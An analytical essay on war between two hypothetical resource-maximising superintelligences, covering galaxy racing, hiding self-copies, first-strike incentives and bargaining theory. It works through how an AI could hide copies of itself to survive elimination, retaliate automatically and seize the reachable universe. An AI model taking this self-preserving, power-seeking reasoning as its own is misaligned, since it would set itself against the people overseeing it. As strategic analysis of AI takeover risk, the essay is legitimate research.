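Lasers powered by a whole galaxy could focus 10³⁵ watts on a planet. Breaking up the Earth would take about 10³² joules, which the lasers would deliver in a thousandth of a second, and the defender would get no warning. But the attacker would aim using information 2.5 million years old, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. Stars and planets move predictably over that time, while a habitat that changes course at random could be anywhere in a huge volume of space.

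Projectiles travelling near light speed can steer towards targets as they approach, but the light from their launch arrives first. If they travel at 90 percent of light speed, the defender could have a quarter of a million years to prepare. A small push from a laser is enough to make them miss, and it takes far less energy than the launch did.

Invasion ships have to slow down before they arrive, which would point their exhaust at the defender for thousands of years. They would then have to fight an opponent with a galaxy's worth of industry while having none of their own.

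On this analysis, a defender that spreads out, keeps moving and watches the sky can hold its galaxy against an equal, and an attacker would use more resources in the war than it could gain. Whoever settles a galaxy first probably keeps it, so a few million years of settlement decide who owns what for the rest of time. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* similarly concludes that if star systems are much easier to defend than to capture, their first allocation could last indefinitely, except where owners trade or give systems away. It also notes that past defensive advantages never lasted, since new weapons eventually overcame both castles and trenches. The forecast of lasting ownership in space therefore depends on technology reaching a point where nobody can invent a better weapon.

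There are exceptions even if the physics is right. An attacker that hates its enemy may not care how much it loses by attacking. An attacker with far more resources might overwhelm the defences by sheer numbers. A young civilisation that still keeps everything around a few stars would be an easy target, and it may be reluctant to move its machines away, because the most efficient power stations and computers may be large, fixed and close to a star. Advanced weapons might also set off chain reactions that destroy whole regions of space. A resource-linear agent could not own a region it had destroyed, but it could still threaten to destroy one.

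The argument also weakens as the distances shrink. The essay *Colder Wars* comes to the opposite conclusion about wars between star systems. Its weapon is an asteroid or small moon, nudged or accelerated towards a planet. An attacker can strike from any direction, the defender may see the rock too late, and breaking it up leaves the same mass heading for the same place. If the attacker takes the rock from the victim's own outer solar system, the victim may not know whom to retaliate against. The defender has advantages too, because a planet can have thick armour, oceans to absorb waste heat and large lasers. However, the asteroid can also carry lasers, and it only has to survive until it hits. According to the essay, it isn't clear which side would win that exchange.

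The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because *Colder Wars* is about defending planets and the defender Millidge considers safe has left them. Together they suggest that claims on distant galaxies could last, while claims inside one solar system remain open to attack. A and B start in the same solar system, so if B falls behind there, it cannot count on holding even the modest share of the Sun it has claimed.

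A newly claimed galaxy also differs from Andromeda in Millidge's example because the colony there begins as a single probe on an asteroid. B's probe would face a month's worth of construction if it landed a month after A's, but a mature civilisation if it landed a million years later. With a lead of weeks, A may therefore face a local fight in every galaxy instead of getting the whole universe. A's colony would still have had longer to grow. If it doubled every week, a four-week lead would make it 16 times as large as B's when B's probe landed.

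### What the race itself burns

Two survivors racing for the same galaxies may also use up some of what they are racing for. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models settlers who hop from one "oasis", such as a star, to the next, with no enforceable property rights in empty ones. Settlers who stop to enjoy an oasis fall behind, so after enough hops those at the frontier are the ones who put everything into going faster. On average, only one of the probes launched from each oasis then survives to found another colony. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that consumes the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks.

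*Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008) doesn't estimate how much would be lost. In Hanson's model, settlers leave behind resources that take too long to exploit, so the total loss could be large or minute. The outcome in the model depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate at a crucial time.

There are good reasons to think that two resource-linear superintelligences would burn rather little. An agent that wants to use its galaxies can travel as fast as one that only wants to spread, as long as it postpones using them until the race is over. The instructions for what to do afterwards add almost nothing to a probe's mass. If they slowed it by one part in a trillion, it would fall behind by a hundredth of a light year over 10 billion light years. Error-correcting codes can keep those instructions from changing along the way, which leaves little variation for natural selection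 to act on. The reachable universe is also finite, and once the last galaxies have owners there is no reason to keep burning fuel.

Launching at higher speeds also takes a fairly small share of the available resources. Sandberg calculates that even an extreme top speed would require resources from a region only 464 times as wide as the one needed to launch at 87 percent of light speed, which means 100 million times the resources. If one solar system is enough for the slower launch, the faster one uses 100 million, or at most one part in 10 trillion of the stars in the reachable universe. Sandberg still warns that agents could waste far more by sending huge numbers of probes, and that over such distances they could no longer enforce any rules they had failed to agree on earlier.

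A simple model shows what happens if extra effort does keep buying territory. Two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each burns an amount c of its own half, and they divide the new galaxy in proportion to what they burned. Player A ends with

(0.5 − c_A) + c_A / (c_A + c_B).

A should keep burning until one more unit of effort gains one unit of territory. Setting the derivative to zero gives c_B / (c_A + c_B)² = 1. The players are identical, so they burn the same amount, and the solution is c = 0.25. Each burns half of what it had, gets half of the new galaxy and ends with 0.75. If they had agreed to divide the new galaxy equally, each would have 1, so the race destroys a quarter of the total.

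That fraction depends on the size of the new territory. When the territory is twice as large as what the players already own, they burn all their resources, and the loss rises to a third. Beyond that size they have nothing more to burn, so the fraction lost shrinks. If the territory is a hundred times their holdings, they lose about 1 percent. If they race for the reachable universe directly from one solar system, the loss is negligible. But if they have to advance in many short stages, each twice the size of the one before, and burn everything they hold at every stage, they lose about half of the reachable universe by the end. The fraction lost to racing therefore depends mostly on how far a probe can fly without stopping to build another.

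The same model can be solved for unequal survivors, such as when the war leaves A with 90 percent of the existing resources and B with 10 percent. If the new territory is at least ten times what they have together, both burn everything, and B gets 10 percent of the territory. B's share is larger when the territory is smaller. For a single new galaxy, A stops after burning 0.22 of its 0.9, because further effort would use more resources than it gained, while B burns all of its 0.1 and takes 32 percent of the galaxy.

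## Estimate the chance that a side is eliminated

An eliminated agent gets no galaxies, whereas a survivor that falls behind may still get some. Nobody can measure the chance of elimination, but we can use simple arithmetic to show what raises it and by how much. The probabilities for hidden copies below are invented to illustrate this.

### What has to be destroyed

Suppose B loses a war to A. In the simplest case, A destroys every copy of B and any records that could be used to rebuild it, so B's share is permanently 0.

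A few copies of B might survive but never regain any resources. They could sit in a forgotten vault, for example, or in a laboratory where A studies them. B's share would then also be 0, so a resource-linear agent would see no difference between this kind of survival and the destruction of every copy, unless the surviving copies had some chance of regaining resources.

B's goals can also outlast B. If B has built a successor with the same goals, and the successor settles the galaxies, B has lost nothing it cares about. Similarly, a war could kill everyone in a company that owns a superintelligence, and the superintelligence could still use the galaxies as they would have wanted.

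Or B might surrender in exchange for a share of the reachable universe. One percent is about 200 million galaxies, which is a lot for an agent that otherwise expects nothing. But the settlement would be hard to enforce, because once B has disarmed, it can't punish A for breaking it.

To eliminate B, A has to remove everything that shares B's goals and could ever acquire resources. Destroying B's data centres may fall well short of that.

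### A hundred hidden stores

Say that B has 100 hidden stores, each with a complete copy of B. A has a 90 percent chance of finding and destroying any given store, and finding one doesn't help it find the others. The chance that A gets all of them is

0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000027,

or about 3 in 100,000. On average ten stores survive. The table gives the chance that A finds every store for other numbers of stores and other levels of skill.

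| Number of stores | A finds each with 90% chance | 99% chance | 99.9% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 0.004% | 37% |

Each time A cuts the share of stores it misses to a tenth, B needs roughly ten times as many stores to be as safe as before. An AI could probably copy itself far more cheaply than a navy can build submarines, so B might be able to keep up.

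But B doesn't know how good A is at searching. Suppose B thinks there is an 80 percent chance that A finds each store with 90 percent probability, and a 20 percent chance that A is much better and finds each with 99.9 percent probability. The average is 92 percent, and 0.92¹⁰⁰ is about 2 in 10,000. That is the wrong calculation, because if A is a brilliant searcher, it is brilliant at all 100 sites. The right one takes the two cases separately:

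0.8 × 0.000027 + 0.2 × 0.905 ≈ 0.18.

B's chance of losing every copy is 18 percent, several hundred times the estimate based on the average. Neither side has fought a superintelligence before, so this kind of uncertainty could be large.

Any single weakness that exposes all the stores has the same effect. If there is a 5 percent chance of one, the total becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.000027 ≈ 0.05003.

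B's chance of being eliminated would remain at least 5 percent even if it built a million more stores. Once an agent has more than a few dozen decent hiding places, nearly all of the remaining danger comes from what those places have in common.

### What the stores have in common

Identical copies of B share the same flaws, so a fault that lets A disable one copy would probably work on the rest. Copies that reason alike may also choose similar hiding places, so A could learn a lot about where the others are by capturing and studying one. B could make its copies different from one another, but a copy that differs enough to escape a shared flaw might also have slightly different goals and use galaxies in ways B doesn't want.

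The stores may also depend on the same suppliers, and today's AI industry has few of them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing, estimates that chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei provide the vast majority of the world's dedicated AI computing power. A hidden flaw in one maker's chips could affect millions of machines. A copy of B that survives on ageing hardware would also need new chips eventually, and A could watch the few places that make them.

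Ownership is also concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used by the world's largest AI developers* notes that in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, which build leading models, mostly rent their computing power from cloud companies, including Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Two rival superintelligences could therefore run on computers owned by the same company.

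These figures describe ownership, which is a poor guide to location because one company can spread its machines over dozens of sites and two companies can rent space in the same building. Power use gives a rough idea of how few sites an attacker might need to hit. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the world's AI chips need over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City consumes. A site drawing one gigawatt could hold up to a tenth of those chips, and it would be very hard to hide.

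An attack on the big sites would destroy most of B's ability to think and fight, but it wouldn't necessarily eliminate B, because a stored copy needs much less hardware than a running one. The concentration of computing is therefore better evidence of how easily an agent could lose a war than of how easily it could lose every copy.

### Computers in orbit

Hardly any of this computing is off the planet. In October 2026, Google launched a test satellite with four of its AI chips (Rojas 2026, *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*). For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that the equivalent of about 16 million Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, was running worldwide at the end of 2025.

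SpaceX has much larger plans. The Federal Communications Commission, the US communications regulator, has authorised the company to launch up to a million data-centre satellites, called Starmind, according to Aviation Week's *FCC Greenlights SpaceX Plan For Orbital Data Centers* (2026). EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan for Up to 1 Million Orbital Compute Modules* (2026) reports that the licence requires one working satellite by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035 and the whole constellation by 2040. Nvidia has designed a 72-processor computer for the satellites, which may fly well before the first deadline. Udinmwen's *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth orbit* (2026) gives 2027 as the planned launch date.

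If every one of a million satellites carried 72 such processors, the constellation would have more computing power than the whole Earth had at the end of 2025. Canales (2026), in *Starmind*, expects a pilot fleet at most. SpaceX says its goal for orbital computing would take thousands of launches a year, and Canales counts about 145 Starship launches a year that regulators have approved or cleared. Computing in orbit would also cost roughly one and a half to more than three times as much as on the ground, by the four independent estimates Canales reviewed. (Canales used to work for Viasat, a satellite company that opposed the licence.)

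Even a full constellation would do little to protect an agent from elimination. The approved orbits are between 500 and 1,002 kilometres up, and in 2007 China destroyed one of its own satellites at an altitude of more than 800 kilometres. Anyone with a good radar can track a satellite in low orbit, so all million satellites would be visible targets. They would also share one design and one operator, so a single flaw or breach could affect all of them.

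### A victor with time to search

B's stores may have to stay hidden indefinitely, because the victor may never stop looking for them, whereas a nuclear submarine only needs to stay hidden for the length of a war.

Even a slow search can find every store if it goes on for long enough. Suppose that each year A has a 1 percent chance of finding each store it hasn't yet found. After 229 years, it has a 90 percent chance of having found any given store, and the chance that it has found all 100 is again 3 in 100,000. The chance that it has found them all rises to 37 percent after 458 years and to more than 99 percent after 1,000 years.

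A can easily make such a search, since it loses so little by delaying and can settle space while it searches. Following B to another star might also be worthwhile. Carl Shulman, who has researched global catastrophic risks, told the podcaster Patel in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* that an attack that used a thousand years of a star's output could still be worthwhile if the attacker then held the target star for a billion years. He declined to say whether attack or defence would have the advantage between stars.

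The search might fail if A can't easily tell whether a hiding place is empty or it has missed a copy of B there, or if B's copies keep moving. But moving makes the copies easier to notice, and if they stay still, their hardware slowly decays.

### Surviving without a way back

The hidden-store calculation gives the chance that A destroys every copy. B's chance of elimination is higher, because B is also effectively eliminated if a store survives but can never win back any resources. This could happen if A claims everything else within reach while the store is hiding.

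Let *n* be the number of stores, *f* the chance that A finds each one, *r* the chance that a store A has missed ever regains a share, and *c* the chance of a weakness that exposes them all. Each store succeeds with probability (1 − *f*) × *r*, so

chance of elimination = *c* + (1 − *c*) × [1 − (1 − *f*) × *r*]ⁿ.

With 100 stores, a 90 percent chance of finding each and a 5 percent chance of a common weakness, the results are as follows.

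| Chance that a surviving store regains a share | Chance that B is eliminated |
|---|---|
| Certain | 5% |
| 1 in 2 | 6% |
| 1 in 10 | 40% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% |

In the bottom row, B almost certainly still exists after the war, but it has a 91 percent chance of never owning anything again. Even this is optimistic for B, because the formula assumes that each store's chance of a comeback is independent of the others. If A controls every launch site on Earth, it blocks all the stores at once.

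The value of *r* is therefore at least as important as the number of hiding places, and there is even less evidence about it. It would be high if B needed only one small, unnoticed launch to start again on an asteroid, and A was too damaged to stop it. If A kept most of its strength through the war, *r* could be close to zero.

### What nuclear forces can and can't teach

Nuclear powers have worked for seventy years on the related problem of protecting their ability to strike back. They hide missiles in submarines, spread bombers and mobile launchers over many places, and put other missiles in silos that only a near-direct hit will destroy. For the hidden stores, spreading out raises *n*, while hiding and hardening lower *f*. A force needs all three to be safe. Wohlstetter's ten sheltered bombers were spread out and hardened, but they weren't safe because they weren't hidden.

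The comparison with software fails in several ways. A submarine that survives can still retaliate because it carries its own missiles, but a copy of B on a hidden computer may have no weapons. Concrete protects a silo against blast but would not stop an attacker from exploiting a flaw in the copy's code. A captured submarine reveals only a little about where the others are, whereas a captured copy could reveal much more because it may have planned the whole network.

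Some of the differences favour the hidden copies. Navies have a limited number of submarines, which a rival can count in port, but nobody could count the copies of an AI, so A might never be sure that it had won. This uncertainty would matter to A only to the extent that it believed the missing copies could come back.

### Korhonen's argument about interstellar attack

Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, applied the lessons of nuclear deterrence to war between civilisations around different stars, and concluded that an unprovoked attack would be a dangerous gamble. To escape punishment, the attacker has to identify the right targets, hit them hard enough, permanently destroy the victim's ability to retaliate, and avoid a pre-emptive attack from any third civilisation that is alarmed by what it has seen. Korhonen multiplies the four chances:

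chance of being attacked in return = 1 − (identify × hit × destroy × no third party).

An attacker that is 95 percent sure of each step has an 18.5 percent chance of suffering a counterattack. If it is only 90 percent sure of each step, the chance rises to 34 percent.

Multiplying the chances assumes that the steps are independent, as the first hidden-store calculation did, but here this overstates the attacker's risk. An attacker with excellent intelligence would probably do well at every step. If the steps always succeeded or failed together, each with a 95 percent chance of success, the risk of a counterattack would be only 5 percent.

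Korhonen's reasons for doubting that an attacker could be so sure don't all apply to a war on Earth. The most important is delay. Even if a million civilisations were spread evenly through the galaxy, neighbours would be about 200 light years apart, so an attacker's information would be at least 400 years old when its weapons arrived. By then, the victim might have built hidden settlements or overtaken the attacker in technology. On Earth, a light-speed signal between two agents takes less than a tenth of a second, and a missile takes about half an hour.

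Survivors are another reason. Korhonen notes that a few thousand people could repopulate a planet and seek revenge, and calculates that 5,000 survivors growing by 1 percent a year would number seven billion in a little over 700 years. That figure is mistaken, since it would take about 1,400 years at 1 percent and 700 years only at 2 percent. A superintelligence could rebuild much faster than people can. But Korhonen's survivors live in a distant system that the attacker may struggle to occupy, whereas B's would be hiding on a planet that A already controls.

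The problem of misjudging an opponent does carry over to Earth. Korhonen imagines a sixteenth-century invader who sees sails off a modern beach resort and concludes that the locals are no match for a war galleon. If B looks weak, it might be weak or it might be pretending. Third parties are at least as much of a problem on Earth, where governments and other AIs would see the attack at once and might be able to reach the attacker.

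A deeper difference is motive. Korhonen assumes that advanced civilisations have plenty of room, and so have no reason to destroy a rival that can't threaten them. Korhonen treats civilisations that expand exponentially and strip every star system as exceptions, and doubts that our galaxy has any, since we haven't seen them. Two resource-linear superintelligences are such exceptions, because each wants all the galaxies and so has reason to remove even a harmless rival that would otherwise keep some.

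The threat needed to deter them would be different too. Korhonen starts from an estimate that being able to destroy any ten cities would deter the United States or Russia. The ten largest American cities have about 8 percent of the country's population, so Korhonen suggests that threatening between 1 and 10 percent of everything the attacker has might be enough. Losing 10 percent of its machines on Earth would barely matter to A unless the loss let a rival overtake it.

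### How both sides could lose everything

Korhonen argues that retaliation is easier than a first strike, because the attacker has to destroy everything while the victim only has to hurt the attacker badly. The victim loses this advantage against a resource-linear agent. If A also has hidden stores, B has to find nearly all of them to retaliate, using whatever it has left after its defeat.

Suppose A's attack eliminates B, A then faces an 18.5 percent chance of a counterattack, and one counterattack in ten would eliminate A. The chance that neither side survives is then under 2 percent. For it to reach the 10 percent used in the invented example at the start of this calculation, retaliation would have to be far more effective, or something would have to destroy both sides at once.

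The least speculative possibility is that a third party eliminates both sides. If the war leaves A and B badly weakened, governments might shut down what remains of both, or another AI might take over. Neither would require new physics, only a third party willing to act in time. A and B would end with nothing, but the galaxies would still be available to others.

Automatic retaliation has a precedent in Perimeter, a system the Soviet Union built in the 1980s to order a nuclear launch if an attack killed the country's leaders. By most accounts, a few officers in a bunker still had to approve the launch, but a superintelligence might remove that step. Once B has lost everything, it gains nothing by destroying A, so A might doubt that B would retaliate. An automatic system would remove that doubt, but it could also strike by mistake. Korhonen considers accidents a minor problem between stars,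 because flights take decades and nobody has to keep weapons on alert, but this reasoning doesn't apply on Earth. B could plausibly build such a system, but it is much less clear that the system could find all of A's copies after B had failed to.

Weapons that spread by themselves would be better suited to the task. Nobody has built machines that copy themselves and attack every computer they find, but such machines could destroy both agents if neither could call them off. On Earth, this would take something like the self-copying factories the agents would need to settle space anyway. If copies of either agent had already left Earth, the machines would have to follow them through the solar system, which is harder, and keep working until no copies remained.

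Any agent able to launch probes to other galaxies could also use them to wreck planets. Korhonen calculates that a one-tonne object at half the speed of light has as much energy as 3.3 billion tonnes of TNT, or about half the world's nuclear stockpile. By the same formula, one of Armstrong and Sandberg's 15-tonne probes, flying at 80 percent of light speed, would have more than 30 times the energy of the entire stockpile. But by the time an agent could launch such probes, it would have machinery around much of the Sun, and the war would no longer be an early one.

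The most speculative weapon would change space itself. Some theories allow empty space to drop into a lower-energy state, starting at one point and spreading at nearly the speed of light, destroying all ordinary matter it reaches. Nobody knows whether this is possible or how anyone could trigger it. Cosmic rays have been colliding at energies far beyond those of any accelerator for billions of years, apparently without triggering it. If a weapon could, no number of hidden stores would help, and the physical damage from a war on Earth would no longer be negligible, because it would extend to the galaxies.

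## Compare striking first with waiting

The simplest case is a secure peace, in which B will never attack and A is certain to get its agreed share. Suppose also, for now, that a war always leaves exactly one survivor, which takes everything.

### A certain share against a gamble

Let *x* be A's peaceful share, *p* its chance of winning if it attacks, and *d*, as before, the fraction of the prize that damage and delay remove. If there are *N* galaxies within reach, peace gives A *xN* of them and an attack gives it (1 − *d*)*pN* on average. *N* appears in both figures, so it cancels, and a resource-linear agent attacks when

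(1 − *d*) × *p* > *x*.

An agent that values every galaxy equally would attack if it had a 60 percent chance of winning all 20 billion galaxies and a 40 percent chance of losing everything. That gamble is worth 12 billion galaxies to it, while a guaranteed half is worth 10 billion. It would make the same choice over ten galaxies, where the figures would be 6 and 5. The chance of losing everything already lowers the gamble's value from 20 billion galaxies to 12 billion, and a larger prize doesn't give that risk any extra weight.

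Physical damage hardly changes how likely an agent must be to win for striking first to be better than waiting. If the war delays settlement by ten years, an agent that would get a half share in peace needs a 50.0000001 percent chance of winning instead of 50 percent.

The share an agent expects in peace matters much more. An agent that expects only a tenth of the universe should attack if its chance of winning is above 10 percent, even if it would probably be destroyed. A weak agent can therefore be as dangerous as a strong one if its share in peace would be smaller than its chance of winning a war.

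The loser may also keep part of the universe. Suppose the winner gets 0.9 and the loser 0.1. If A's chance of winning is *p*, an attack is then worth 0.1 + 0.8*p* to it. A needs only a 25 percent chance of winning to match a peaceful share of 0.3, because it would still keep something if it lost. To match a peaceful share of 0.7 it needs 75 percent, because winning no longer gives it the whole universe.

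Governments with nuclear rivals need much better odds. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even a superintelligent AI probably couldn't help an attacker reliably disarm a well-protected nuclear force in a strike. The attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden bombers at the same time. That would take thousands of uncertain steps, with no realistic way to test the whole plan, and the defender could keep adding decoys.

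Suppose the attack had 1,000 independent steps, each with a 99.9 percent chance of working. The chance that all of them worked would be only 37 percent. A government would be foolish to risk its cities at those odds, but a resource-linear agent with a peaceful share of 0.3 would attack, even if a single failure meant losing everything. Fearon's argument gives a good reason to expect low values of *p*, but a low *p* wouldn't necessarily deter this kind of agent.

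### Fear of the rival

Now suppose A can't be sure that B will keep the peace. Say A's share in peace is 0.5, and its chance of winning everything is 0.45 if it strikes first and 0.25 if B does. B's chances are the same with the roles reversed, so 30 percent of wars leave no survivor. If A trusted B completely, it would wait, since its 0.5 share in peace is more than the 0.45 it could expect from striking first.

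Let *q* be the chance that B attacks. Waiting is then worth

(1 − *q*) × 0.5 + *q* × 0.25 = 0.5 − 0.25*q*,

and striking is still worth 0.45, as long as A can always get its attack in first. Striking becomes the better choice once *q* passes 20 percent.

Schelling expresses the threshold by comparing two mistakes. If A attacks a rival that would have kept the peace, it loses 0.05. If it waits for a rival that was going to attack, it loses 0.20, the difference between striking first and being second. The first loss is a quarter of the second, so A should strike when the odds of an attack are better than one to four, a 20 percent chance. If A can't be sure of striking first, it has less to gain by attacking. If both attack at the same moment and each has a 0.35 chance of winning, A loses only 0.10 by waiting for an attacker, and the threshold rises to a one in three chance of attack.

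A might also worry that B is afraid of A, that B thinks A is afraid of B, and so on. These layers of fear might seem to turn a small chance of attack into a large one. In Schelling's model, both sides know the chance that each will attack when it shouldn't, whether because it malfunctions, acts irrationally or misjudges what it stands to gain.

Under these conditions, the two sides' fears don't build on each other, and the result is either no deliberate attack or a certain war. With the one-in-three threshold, if each side has a 30 percent chance of attacking by mistake, neither attacks on purpose. Each can see that the other has decided to wait, so only the original risk of a mistake remains. But if B's chance of a mistake is 35 percent, A attacks in self-defence. B can predict this, so it attacks too.

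Small risks do add up over time, so the danger depends on how long the agents are exposed to each other as well as on how reliable each of them is. In another version of the model, the players take turns, and the decision to strike first depends on the total chance of a mistaken attack over all the remaining turns. If B has a 1 percent chance of attacking by mistake each year, the total passes the 20 percent threshold after 23 years, and a side that expected to stay within B's reach that long would do better to attack at once. If the chance is one in 100,000 a year, the total takes about 22,000 years to pass the threshold, by which time both agents should have left Earth.

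### When neither side knows the other's intentions

Schelling's result depends on both sides knowing the chance of a mistaken attack. In *Causes of War*, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) describe a model in which each side knows its own reluctance to attack but has to guess the other's, so fear can spread from one side to the other.

The following numbers are invented, but they meet the model's conditions. Whoever strikes first wins 70 percent of the time, and each side loses the equivalent of 0.1 of the universe in a war. Each agent also has a private loss from attacking, such as the value it puts on a promise to its owners. This loss is equally likely to be any value between 0.09 and 0.195.

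An agent that expects its rival to keep the peace can get 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 by attacking or 0.5 by waiting. It attacks only if its private loss from attacking is below 0.1, which is true of about one agent in ten. An agent that expects an attack can raise its chance of winning from 30 to 50 percent by attacking at the same time, so it attacks if its private loss is below 0.2, which is true of every agent.

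The other nine in ten would rather have peace, but each knows its rival has a one-in-ten chance of attacking regardless. That is enough to make agents with private costs just above 0.1 attack too, which brings the total to 19 percent. When the rest allow for this, the total rises to 27 percent, then 35 percent, and so on until every agent attacks. War is certain, although any two of these agents would have been better off if both had waited. Baliga and Sjöström call this the Hobbesian trap.

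In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon thought it far-fetched that two states would fight if each wanted to attack only when the other did, since communication should easily solve the problem. He also cites the political scientist Robert Powell's argument that rational adversaries would not get into a spiral of reciprocal fear at all. Baliga and Sjöström are less optimistic about communication. In their model, a friendly message can help if committed aggressors are rare and some agents are reluctant enough to fight that they will take a chance on peace, but an aggressor can send the same message.

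The disagreement is largely about what each side can know. If two superintelligences could inspect each other's goals, they would be close to Schelling's case. If they couldn't, A might start a war because of what it believed about B, even if B was harmless. The editors of Kreps and colleagues note that a rival may attack because it fears a disarming strike, even if such a strike is technically impossible.

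### Whether any split can hold

If A would rather attack than accept half, B could offer it more. But B also has to prefer its smaller share to attacking. Fearon's paper gives the condition for a peaceful split, meaning one where neither side would gain by attacking.

Let *p* be A's chance of winning if A attacks first, and *s* its chance if B attacks first. Someone always wins, so B's chance when it attacks first is 1 − *s*. Let *c*ₐ and *c*ᵦ be what the war costs each side, measured as fractions of the universe. A accepts a share *x* only if

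*x* ≥ *p* − *c*ₐ,

and B accepts the rest only if

1 − *x* ≥ 1 − *s* − *c*ᵦ.

The second line is the same as *x* ≤ *s* + *c*ᵦ. So *x* has to lie between *p* − *c*ₐ and *s* + *c*ᵦ, and there is room for it only if

*p* − *s* ≤ *c*ₐ + *c*ᵦ.

The left side is the first-strike advantage, and the right side is the two agents' combined loss from the war. Suppose each agent wins 60 percent of the time when it strikes first and 40 percent when its rival does. If war loses each of them 0.15, each needs at least 0.45, and any split between 45–55 and 55–45 will hold. If war loses each of them only 0.05, each needs at least 0.55. That adds up to 1.1 universes, so no split can satisfy both.

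Powell (2006) writes the condition for a war that destroys a fraction *d* of whatever the winner gets. A then needs *p*(1 − *d*) and B needs (1 − *s*)(1 − *d*), and the two can't add up to more than 1. This gives

(*p* − *s*) × (1 − *d*) ≤ *d*.

If delay is the only cost, *d* comes straight from Ord's figures.

| Delay caused by the war | Largest first-strike advantage that leaves a split |
|---|---|
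| Ten years | 2 parts in a billion |
| A thousand years | 2 parts in 10 million |
| A million years | 0.02 percentage points |
| A hundred million years | 2 percentage points |
| A billion years | 25 percentage points |

If a war would last ten years, a first-strike advantage of more than 2 parts in a billion leaves no split that both sides would prefer to attacking. Almost any real advantage would be larger than that. An attack that gave its victim one second less to react could easily change the odds by one in a thousand. It is reassuring that a war would damage so little of the universe, but this also makes peace very hard to keep, because each side has so little to lose by fighting.

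The agents would be safer if attacking first were a handicap, as it could be if an attack exposed the attacker's hidden machines. Then *p* would be smaller than *s* and their demands would add up to less than 1, so some split would always satisfy both agents.

Even if neither striking first nor waiting gives an advantage, the range of workable splits is only as wide as *d*. For a ten-year war, the two sides would therefore have to agree on A's chance of winning to within 2 parts in a billion. If each believed it had a 51 percent chance of winning, no split would satisfy both.

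Real disagreements have been much larger. According to Fearon, before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, the Japanese chief of staff put the chance of winning at about 50 percent if Japan attacked immediately, while Russian leaders were almost certain that Russia would win. Japan had better intelligence and a better idea of how good its own army was. The Russians would have had little reason to believe Japan if it had told them this, and describing the plan of attack might have ruined it. Two superintelligences might be excellent forecasters and still have the same reason to keep their plans secret.

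### Why they can't just agree to avoid the waste

Powell points out that there is always some agreement both sides would prefer to war. Instead of fighting, they could hold a lottery with the same odds as the war and give everything to the winner. Avoiding a ten-year war this way would save about 30 galaxies.

But the loser of the lottery still has its weapons and would get nothing by accepting the result, so it would do better to attack. The same is true of any other division that gives one side less than it could get by striking first. The agents also can't rely on the threat of later punishment, which often sustains cooperation between rivals that meet repeatedly. As Fearon notes, a permanently eliminated side can't punish anybody. Any device that made promises binding would naturally be designed to lower the incentive to strike first.

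Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often caused wars in this way. In 1914 European leaders apparently believed that attacking first was a great advantage, but they had been at peace for years with the same weapons. Even during the crisis, they took up the military case for striking first only late, and had to weigh it against the political damage of looking like the aggressor. Fearon thinks such advantages more often narrow the range of workable settlements, which makes other causes of war more dangerous.

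That is somewhat reassuring about governments, which lose a great deal in a war. But *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's reasoning to states racing to build superintelligence and identifies a significant risk of pre-emptive war. For resource-linear agents, the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war is already narrow, so a much smaller first-strike advantage would eliminate it.

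### A war that might eliminate both sides

Mutual elimination is the only damage from war that could be large for these agents. Let *m* be the chance that neither side survives, whichever attacks first, and let *w* be the first striker's chance of winning if either side survives. Striking first is then worth (1 − *m*) × *w*, ignoring the tiny loss from delay.

Suppose the two sides are equally strong and split the universe in half. Neither gains by attacking as long as (1 − *m*) × *w* is no more than one half, or

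*w* ≤ 1 / (2(1 − *m*)).

| Chance that neither survives (*m*) | Highest *w* at which an equal split holds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 2% | 51% |
| 10% | 56% |
| 20% | 63% |
| 30% | 71% |
| 50% or more | any value |

If the chance of mutual elimination is 50 percent, even a first striker that was sure to beat its rival whenever anyone survived would get no more than half on average, so it would have no reason to attack. At 10 percent, peace holds only if striking first gives a fairly modest advantage. In the earlier example of retaliation against an attacker with hidden stores, the chance was under 2 percent, so peace would hold only if striking first gave almost no advantage.

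When the sides are unequal, the stronger one needs a larger share. Suppose A wins 80 percent of the time when it strikes first and B wins 30 percent of the time when it strikes first, again counting only wars with a survivor. With *m* at 10 percent, A needs at least 72 percent and B at least 27 percent. A split of 72.5 to 27.5 would hold, but an equal split would give A a strong reason to attack.

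The table assumes that *m* is the same however the war begins, but a surprise attack might reduce it. Suppose each side has an automatic system for retaliation, and a war that both see coming has a 30 percent chance of eliminating both. If a surprise attack could disable the rival's system and cut that chance to 5 percent, the limit on *w* would fall from 71 to 53 percent. A side with *w* at 60 percent could expect 0.42 from a war both saw coming and 0.57 from a surprise attack. The retaliation systems would then make a first strike more likely, because each side would have a reason to disable the other's system before its own was hit.

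### When a shared catastrophe doesn't deter

Mutual elimination deters an attack only if waiting avoids it. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, analyses a race in which waiting doesn't help. Two rivals are about to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in this model can outperform people at all cognitive tasks. The first to deploy pays a cost *I* and has a probability π of getting a safe system worth *V*. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs both rivals *D*. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

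leader: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

follower: −(1 − π)*D*.

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a rival compares them. Leading is better whenever π*V* exceeds *I*, however bad the catastrophe would be.

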